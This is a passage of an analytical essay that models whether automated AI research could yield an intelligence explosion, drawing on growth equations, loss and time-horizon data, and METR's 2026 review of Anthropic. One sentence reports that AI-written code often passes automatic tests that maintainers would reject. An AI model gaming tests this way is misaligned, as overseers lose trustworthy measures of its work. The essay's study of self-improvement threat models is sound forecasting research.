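Suppose that AI can do all of the research. Software that needs half the computing lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so labour is proportional to efficiency: L = C × A, where C is the computing available to run them. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

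dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, the feedback elasticity p is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from better software more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Economists usually express the same threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Growth is singular if r stays above 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so values of r from different papers aren't always comparable.) The table assumes the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

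| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.33 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Feedback elasticity, p | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| All doublings together | 46 months | infinite | infinite |

Ord regards this model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, not just cheaper to run.

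The ratio r can be estimated from two historical growth rates. In Jones's equation, efficiency grows at the percentage rate δ × L^λ × A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant while the number of researchers rises, the extra labour has to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when efficiency grows r times as fast as labour. For example, if the number of researchers has doubled every two years while efficiency has doubled every year, r is 2.

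But r alone doesn't determine how soon a singularity would come. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, sets λ to 0.4 and β to 0.32, so r is 1.25 and p would be 1.08. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0.8 gives the same r but a p of 1.2. If efficiency initially grows at 70% a year, as in GATE, Ord's equation has it becoming infinite after about 18 years with GATE's values and about 7 years with the second pair.

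### Estimates from past research

GATE takes its r of 1.25 from the software estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). For each of four fields, the paper has a single average rate of efficiency growth, covering 4 to 21 years. *Estimating Idea Production* measures labour by counting the people who had published papers in the field.

| Field | Period | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
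|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the four ranges include values below 1. The ranges also depend on the prior probabilities, because one figure per field is too little to test whether the equation fits.

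The best data are 255 readings of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. From these, Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be above or below 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of research input (23%) would give 2.4, but that method works only when growth is steady, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Research input here means test runs per day, not people, so the estimate may be better evidence about computing than about labour.

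They estimate r at only about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole US economy. Even with 66 years of data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on progress. The number of researchers and productivity rose so steadily together that the data gave only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used data from several areas of software and found that efficiency had probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which puts r above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Only one of their three 90% ranges lies wholly above 1, and they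 warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out how software progress would speed up at such values. Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and software progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the same equation, efficiency becomes infinite at about month 19.

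The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord caps λ at 1, because duplicated work can only make extra researchers less useful. We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, but we learn hardly anything about each one separately. If we keep the ratio the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ set to 1 and about 44 months with λ set to 0.5.

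"Ten times as fast" also refers only to software. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing. If the supply of computing stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall AI progress at its recent pace, and a tenfold software speed-up would make overall progress only five times as fast.

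The true r could be lower or higher than these estimates. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training run. Estimates of r also depend on who is counted as a researcher, especially in a young field. If efficiency and the number of specialists both double every year, while the number of researchers in the wider area doubles every three years, then r is 1 if we count only specialists and 3 if we count everyone.

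### Partial automation and linked loops

All of these calculations apply only once AI does all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a condition that also applies earlier, when people and AI share the work. The condition holds if better software raises capability, and higher capability raises research effort, by enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips.

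The calculation measures capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. It assumes that efficiency, staff and chips have all tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. With that return, progress accelerates on its own if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold, and according to the paper, even the fourfold figure is an overestimate.

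This negative result is sensitive to the estimates used. The same paper cites an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development, not just the initial training run. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough. If the engineers had become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds. According to the paper, the gain per point is also probably rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current value.

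Software research doesn't have to explode by itself, either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that raise each other's productivity, while higher economic output pays for more research. A small example of our own shows why such links matter. Let software X and hardware Y both start at 1, with

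dX/dt = X^0.7 × Y^0.4 and dY/dt = Y^0.7 × X^0.4

If either quantity stayed constant, the other's elasticity would be 0.7 and its growth rate would fall. But they rise together and stay equal, so each follows dX/dt = X^1.1, which reaches infinity after ten units of time.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, but the date depends on equations that nobody has tested at such speeds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating progress alone: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These probabilities are judgements rather than measurements, and the highest is for chip production, the slowest loop.

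### When researchers have to wait for chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a laboratory with unlimited labour could still run out of computing for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula

pace = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where X is now the computing available for experiments and L is labour, both equal to 1 today. If ρ (rho) is below zero, the scarcer input limits progress. The table shows how much faster research becomes if labour is unlimited and computing stays the same.

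| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32-fold |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024-fold |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson puts the limit at about 30-fold for ρ = −0.2. A small error in ρ can therefore change the predicted speed-up from modest to enormous. But if computing for experiments is fixed and β is above zero, any negative ρ rules out a singularity in this model, because once labour is abundant, more of it adds nothing, and the exponent on A drops from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β.

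A value of zero doesn't guarantee an explosion either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If companies spend their money efficiently, a 1% rise in labour adds only about a third of 1% to research effort. If that share persisted after automation, and experiments got no cheaper, the return to all research inputs together would have to exceed 3 for software feedback to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, but the growth rates above imply a return of 1 to 2.1.

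History offers some evidence against a strongly negative ρ. The amount of computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. With a ρ of −1, giving the same researchers a thousand times as much computing would only have doubled their pace. Davidson found this argument fairly persuasive in the discussion of his article, and concluded that ρ in the simple formula should be above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, rather than computing in general.

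That distinction also determines what we can conclude from the main attempt to measure ρ. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate how easily one can replace the other. If a laboratory's research computing and its largest training run both grow tenfold, the laboratory has ten times as much computing for experiments but can run no more experiments of near-frontier size than before.

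According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but don't support that conclusion if small experiments remain informative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

Better algorithms may relieve the bottleneck. Forethought notes that they have reduced the computing needed for experiments as well as for training runs. If the computing needed for a useful experiment is inversely proportional to A, the number of experiments rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the exponent returns to 1 + λ − β. But this doesn't help if a useful experiment has to use, say, a hundredth of the computing in a full training run, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of those, however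 good the algorithms are. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this, but nobody knows how much better.

Computing could also limit the value of the ideas themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases.

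### Can a model learn from itself?

The estimates so far assume that AI research can keep producing better systems given enough labour and computing. Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* that a system learning mainly from its own output will get worse. In Zenil's model of self-training, each generation learns from a mixture of outside information and text the previous generation produced. If the outside share shrinks towards zero, the system loses diversity and drifts away from the truth.

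Suppose a model uses a rare word in one of every 1,000 samples on average, and its successor learns from 1,000 of these samples. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear in them. A successor that copies the frequencies in its training data will then never use the word, and neither will any later generation. Common expressions can also become more or less frequent by chance, and without outside data, nothing corrects these changes.

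The loss of diversity depends on sample size as well as on the share of outside data. Diversity here means the chance that two outputs differ. Without outside data, if each generation of models copies the frequencies in 1,000 samples from the previous one, diversity falls by 0.1% a generation on average and eventually disappears. But if the sample starts at 1,000 and doubles every generation, the expected loss over all generations is only about 0.2%. The larger samples would preserve existing information but would not add any.

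The larger problem is that the premise may not fit the systems people expect to improve themselves. Zenil counts simulator results, feedback from the environment and answers approved by an external checker as outside information, and accepts that the collapse doesn't follow if the share of such information stays above some minimum. Training on problems whose answers a program can check therefore brings in outside information. An AI also gets outside information when it changes a training algorithm, runs it and measures the result.

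Zenil replies that popular accounts of the singularity imagine systems that need less and less human or environmental input. But a fully automated laboratory would still run experiments, and it could get all of its outside information from running code. Autonomy from humans therefore doesn't eliminate the share of information that comes from outside.

The argument is stronger where checking is difficult. In biology, for example, an AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. External checks make it possible to avoid Zenil's collapse, but they don't show that r is above 1.

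### More researchers than any field has had

Estimates of r come from research communities far smaller than an automated one would be. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. If λ is 0.5 at every scale, 10,000 times as much labour makes progress 100 times as fast, but no data set covers such an increase.

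Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this extrapolation is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The tools available for dividing and coordinating work limit how much labour can be useful at any time. Better tools, such as software that manages teams of AI agents, raise that limit.

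The strength of the feedback depends on how fast the ceiling on useful labour rises. Suppose, as a simplification, that the ceiling is proportional to A^k and the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. If k is below 1, the ceiling eventually becomes the tighter limit, and the elasticity p is then 1 + kλ − β. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.7, r is 1.43.

| k | Elasticity p once the ceiling binds | Result |
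|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.3 (the ceiling never takes over) | singularity |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | singularity, but later |
| 0.7 | 1 | exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | slowing growth |

Past data can yield the same λ and β in all four cases. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so the ceiling would have had little effect on past data. An r above 1 therefore supports only the claim that feedback would be strong enough for singular growth if the power law that fitted human research also held for a vastly larger AI workforce with enough computing power.

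An r below 1 would be more informative in this model, because a ceiling on useful labour can only weaken the feedback. It still wouldn't be proof, because AI researchers might also become more intelligent or think in more varied ways, which a head count doesn't measure.

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as making a small language model faster to train. The results would show when extra agents start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. The experiment could separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find, which is rarely possible with historical data. Its findings would apply only to the group sizes and tools tested.

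## What do measurements of AI progress show up to late 2026?

If AI already fed back strongly into its own development, records of AI progress should show acceleration, and several do. The acceleration is sharpest in loss, one of the metrics that Jafari and colleagues want operators to log.

### Loss before and after February 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the loss of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model has completed pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that usually follows. Companies rarely release base-model losses, and Pachocki did so to argue for shared limits on development.

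*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

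OpenAI tests on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心, gives some of the losses in the table. It also gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). The third column converts each loss into a typical probability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | AECI score |
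|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | – |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The second line is fitted to less than a year of data, and 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

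*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that his company's curve also steepened, but by less. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November 2026, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier pace. The two companies use different test data and units, so their levels can't be compared, but the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one on each curve can be.

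### What a break in loss can and can't tell us

A paper from December 2025 took the absence of a break in the pretraining loss trend as evidence against self-improvement. The break came about two months later, but the inference was already weak because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A laboratory could therefore have had years of strong feedback in reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss trend.

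In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models improve for reasons other than lower base-model loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models (13.3 points a year). Ivanov acknowledges that it is uncertain whether the same fraction holds for models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

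A break in the trend is no better as evidence for self-improvement. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated ideas and spare computing. If so, the slow trend before the break was as unusual as the fast one after it. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year, so the recent pace is about three times the average, not seven. The table fits this explanation fairly well. GPT-4.5 was already at 0.876 in early 2025, but it was an unusually large model, and OpenAI's next releases did not build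 on it.

That example also shows why Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. A bigger training run lowers loss without any new idea, so a plot against time can't show how much of the drop came from compute and how much from new ideas.

Part of the curve's shape may come from how loss is measured. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are 10% longer, an equally good model has a loss about 10% higher, so 0.91 would become 1.00. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises the possibility that the published figures don't correct for this. Without a correction, some progress in 2023 and 2024 would not show up, and the later bend would look too sharp. The post also reports that Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI has only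 a small amount of held-out data.

Ord also notes that recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov got much the same result with web text as with code, which counts against this explanation. Low losses are also not unique to OpenAI's models, since Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to GPT-5.6 Sol. I think a real acceleration on top of a real slump is more likely than an artefact, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributes.

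The bend would trigger the alarm that Jafari and colleagues propose. Their capability measure for a single test is log(L_ref/L). With GPT-3.5 as the reference, it rises from 0.091 at GPT-4o to 0.263 at GPT-6.2 Astra, a factor of 2.9. METR's two slopes imply that its rate of increase rises by a factor of 8.4. The elasticity p between the two points is therefore about 2, the value for a hyperbola. If the reference loss were 2 instead, as it might be for an operator with an older starting model, p would be about 11. Yet METR's fit consists of two straight lines, on each of which loss falls at a constant speed, and it contains no feedback.

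Extending the second line doesn't give a meaningful date either. It would reach zero loss in late 2031, when the measure would become infinite, but no model can predict the code perfectly. OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss can go. If the floor is 0.7, GPT-6.2 Astra has removed 70% of the avoidable loss that GPT-4o still had; if it is 0.5, only 35%. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence, so a flattening loss curve wouldn't show that gains in intelligence were slowing.

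### Time horizons double faster

METR's time horizon includes the effects of later training. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of some leading models. The last column gives the horizon's doubling time, calculated between consecutive rows.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
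| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

At first, this looks like singular growth because each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's trend lines show a similar change. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year.

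The last row is very uncertain, however. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The latest doubling time would be 8.1 months at the low end, which would mean progress had slowed, and 1.3 months at the high end. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper bound on its ability.

By May 2026, the best model was Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, and METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Taken literally, that is less than half a doubling since February, but at that length the estimate depends as much on the supply of hard tasks as on the model. METR added longer tasks in November to address this.

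In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks are all software development, and that recent gains may owe a lot to tools such as code interpreters. These are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of general intelligence, but weaker reasons to doubt the acceleration, because he accepts that the 80% version of the graph has the same general shape. He also cites a chart that shows Mythos not far off the ECI trend, though later data from inside Anthropic make that trend look steeper.

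Models can also pass tests without doing useful work. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one well-known benchmark. If models improve faster at passing tests than at the work itself, benchmark scores can accelerate even if usefulness doesn't.

### Eight curves for four metrics

Letting a line bend can improve its fit, because the extra parameter can always be adjusted to fit the last data point. A participant in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises this objection to comparing a bent line with a straight one. The remedy is to judge each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it.

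Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, measured the error of its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process.

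Progress had clearly sped up on the first three metrics. The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But on any single metric, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. The hyperbola was one of eight candidates and was not the best predictor, but the test was too short to rule out every hyperbola.

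WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its data best. It allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions companies have not been training for. The other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks without such checks. WeirdML is weak evidence for this because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, but it is the only one of the four metrics that tests it.

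### How one change can bend every curve

Reasoning models arrived alongside more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Any of these could temporarily speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

Compute for reinforcement learning can grow unusually fast for a while if its share of training compute rises. Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, and the share going to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 450-fold, or about 21-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth soon falls back to about threefold a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that something like this explains the faster doubling of METR's horizon. If so, the horizon will return to its old doubling rate, and the lasting effect will be that it reaches each level less than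 a year earlier than under the old trend.

The agreement between the metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that people choose benchmarks with the current models in mind, so ECI and the time horizon may have bent in 2024 because of a shared measurement artefact. The two metrics also overlap in subject matter.

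In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break in ECI came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. Each company has therefore had a single doubling, whereas two doublings across the whole field would have made it four times as fast as before. He suggests that the second break may be the same change in training methods, reaching Anthropic a year later.

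### A doubled pace at Anthropic

This question matters because Anthropic's break is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company from inside, with access to training metrics, compute allocations, benchmark results for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

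The estimate of the pace relies heavily on unreleased models. thezvi explains that with public models alone, the record could show just a step up when Mythos appeared, with the same slope before and after. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterwards. A steeper slope would have very different consequences from a jump, which happens only once.

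Companies complete models some time before releasing them, so including unreleased models creates its own small bias unless analysts date the older models by completion too. If they date the older models by release and the latest ones by completion, say three months before release, then twelve months of steady progress appears to take nine. That would make the pace look a third faster, but not twice as fast.

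Newer figures point the same way but show how rough the rates are. In Kaplan's data, as reported by 机器之心, Anthropic's internal models scored 175.8 on AECI in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The first gain amounts to 72 points a year and the second to 27. Calculating an elasticity from these three readings would give about −34.

METR's reasons for crediting AI are harder to judge. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's summary, explains that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic also redacted an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several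 ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Ever larger training runs don't seem to be the explanation. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, well below what outsiders had assumed. Kaplan credits better algorithms, but that doesn't settle whether people or AI found them, or how much the company's growing stock of chips for experiments helped.

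A rough calculation shows what METR's view requires. If staff account for a third of research costs, as in the estimate quoted earlier, and progress keeps pace with research effort, then making staff k times as productive speeds up research by a factor of k^(1/3). AI would have to make staff 8 times as productive to produce the whole doubling, and 2.8 times as productive to produce half of it (a factor of 1.41, since 1.41 × 1.41 = 2).

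| Gain in staff productivity | Resulting speed-up of research | Share of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.26-fold | one third |
| 2.8-fold | 1.41-fold | one half |
| 4-fold | 1.59-fold | two thirds |
| 8-fold | 2-fold | all |

In one of the METR notes, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold increase in code merged per day by Anthropic's engineers implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. The engineers themselves estimated a fourfold gain, which is probably too high. METR's conclusion requires a 2.8-fold gain, which lies between these figures, so it is plausible on public evidence. But nostalgebraist's explanation is also plausible, and both can be partly right.

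### Two curves with a date built in

The forecasts that contain a singularity get it from the choice of curve. The timelines model for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might overtake people, published in April 2025, includes a super-exponential option in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. In the terms of the growth laws above, the horizon follows a power law with p of about 1.15.

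One argument for a curve of this kind is that an AI able to match human experts on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. But this shows only that the horizon may become infinite at some point, not that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or that this pattern began in 2025.

In a June 2025 critique, the physicist who blogs as titotal objected that the assumed curve determined the forecast almost regardless of the data. The table shows why for a target horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work.

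| Horizon at the start | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

Starting 3,600 times lower delays the exponential by more than four years but the super-exponential by only 15 months. No starting point, however low, could delay the super-exponential beyond month 45, so its forecast depends little on measurements of how capable AI is today.

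Recent evidence on the AI 2027 scenario is mixed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. The length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is a useful check because real work is messier than a benchmark, but the length of tasks that people hand over also depends on their habits. However, thezvi puts METR's estimate of the speed of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

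In 2026, Cam Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to several measures of AI progress, estimating the date of the singularity from the data instead of fixing it in advance. This method can't identify a date when a series is close to a straight line, because moving the singularity later makes the hyperbola straighter, so the fit keeps improving, or at least gets no worse. Only one of Pedersen's series, a count of research papers, curved enough to give a definite date. That count measures how much attention researchers give to a subject. It can rise sharply when the subject becomes fashionable, and it has to level off when researchers run out of time to write papers, regardless of how AI is progressing by then.

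### A steeper line or the start of a hyperbola

As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that AI has been improving at programming and mathematics faster than it did in 2023, and reasonable evidence that AI assistance has recently contributed to this speedup at one leading company. Singular growth would require the pace of improvement to keep rising without limit, and one or even two doublings of that pace are compatible with both singular and non-singular growth laws.

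If an index rises by 8 points in one year and 16 in the next, roughly the size of the change in ECI, two straight lines can describe it, as in Epoch AI's best fit. So can a hyperbola whose slope is 8 points a year at the start and 16 at the end of year two.

| Year | Gain on two straight lines | Gain on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 24 | 22.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 43 |
| 4 | 56 | 77 |
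| 6 | 88 | 396 |
| 6.83 | 101 | infinite |

Over the first two years, the period with data, the curves for a singularity and for steady progress are never more than about 1.4 points apart. This difference is smaller than the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay noticed in METR's chart between models with the same date, which may be just different versions of one base model.

The choice of scale matters here too. METR's recent trend for Anthropic is a steady 29 points a year on the index. If each doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points, that trend means efficiency doubles about every eight weeks. This growth is very fast but exponential, with an elasticity of 0 on the index and 1 in efficiency. For the elasticity in efficiency to rise above 1, the index line has to keep bending upwards. The record so far contains one bend for each company. In the example above, the two curves take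 until year four to be 21 points apart, a distance Anthropic's models now cover in about nine months.

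## What can be certified over a limited period?

A laboratory can claim that capability will not pass a stated level before a stated date, which is a weaker claim than that capability will never become infinite. For example, it can claim that its best model at the end of 2027 will be at most 16 times as capable as its best model at the start of that year. Unlike a claim about the unlimited future, this claim can be judged without knowing the growth law above the stated level, and a measurement at the end of the year can show whether it was true.

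The Osgood condition no longer matters either. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and is rising at 0.693 a year, the pace of yearly doubling, and that the feedback elasticity p stays at or below 2 at every level capability passes through. The fastest path these assumptions allow is 1/(1 − 0.693t), which reaches 3.3 after one year and infinity after 1.44 years. The assumptions permit a singularity, but they also imply that capability will not pass 3.3 within the year. If p could be as high as 3, the fastest path would reach infinity in under nine months, and the assumptions would set no limit on capability for the year.

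### Four rounds in a year

Limits on the rounds of improvement give a simpler bound. If each round takes at least three months and at most doubles capability, then at most four rounds can finish in a year, so capability can grow at most 16-fold (four doublings). Ord's theorem needs only a minimum time per round, but it proves only that growth is finite. Adding a limit on the gain per round gives a numerical bound.

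| Shortest round | Rounds in a year | Limit if a round adds at most 50% | Limit if it at most doubles capability | Limit if it at most quadruples capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2.25-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 months | 4 | 5-fold | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 1 month | 12 | 130-fold | 4,096-fold | 17 million-fold |

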